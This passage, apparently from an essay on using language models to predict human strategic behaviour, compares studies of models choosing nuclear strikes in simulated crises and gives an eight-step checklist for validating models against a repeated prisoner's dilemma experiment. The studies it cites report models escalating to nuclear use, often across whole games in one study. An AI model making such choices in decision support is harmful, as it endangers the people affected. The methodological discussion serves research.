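In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use than Payne did. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose one action in each of 76 crises. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Part of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, while theirs counts single choices. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, or about 31 choices between the two sides. Even a 2% chance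 at each choice would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of such games. That is still well below Payne's 20 in 21, so the escalating exchanges, the scoring or the accidents probably mattered too.

The benchmark also shows that a single run can be unreliable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. They had no human baseline either.

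Neither study needs a human baseline to show how these models behave. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that militaries already use AI to support decisions, so the models' behavior is worth knowing in itself. But a human baseline is essential for using the results to predict what human leaders would do.

### A worked checklist

Suppose a researcher wants to use models to predict whether longer relationships would make people more cooperative. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment provides a human benchmark, because it tested δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75 with rewards of 32, 40 and 48 for mutual cooperation. The researcher could test the models as follows:

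1. **Copy the human experiment.** Use the same payoffs, the same values of δ and a new partner for each game. The students played at least 23 games each, so the prompt should include results from earlier games.
2. **Hold back some of the human data.** Adjust the prompt using only the results for a reward of 32, then leave it alone and predict the other two. With a reward of 40, people's cooperation rose from 18% to 59%. A model that cooperated 38% of the time at both values of δ would match their average and miss the entire increase.
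3. **Choose several models in advance and report them all.** Otherwise, the best match may be a lucky one.
4. **Change the option order and the wording.** Two orders and three neutral wordings make six versions of each game. With three rewards and two values of δ, that is 36 conditions. Thirty games in each would take about 6,500 choices per model, which is affordable for small models, since SILICA's 9,115 runs needed only one consumer graphics card.
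5. **Vary the partner.** Include tit-for-tat and permanent defection as well as other models. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) measures whether a change in wording has a larger effect when two models play each other than when one plays a fixed program. If a new wording lowers cooperation by 10 points against fixed programs but by 30 between models, their interaction has added 20 points to the effect.
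6. **Make cooperation the better move in every round.** A model that still defects in the last round is probably following a remembered pattern or misreading the payoffs.
7. **Report distributions as well as averages.** Show how many players followed each strategy, how much they differed and how often a model failed to answer. Thirty runs of one model show how consistent it is and can't replace thirty different people.
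8. **Decide beforehand what counts as success.** One reasonable standard is that the predicted change must be within 10 points of the human one in all six versions of the prompt.

A model that passed the test would be a reasonable choice for predicting the effect of δ at similar payoffs. Using it to predict the effect of punishment or reputation would require a new test against people who had played under that rule. No experiment can reproduce the real stakes of a nuclear crisis, but researchers can at least give human experts the same scenarios as the models, as Jensen and colleagues recommend.
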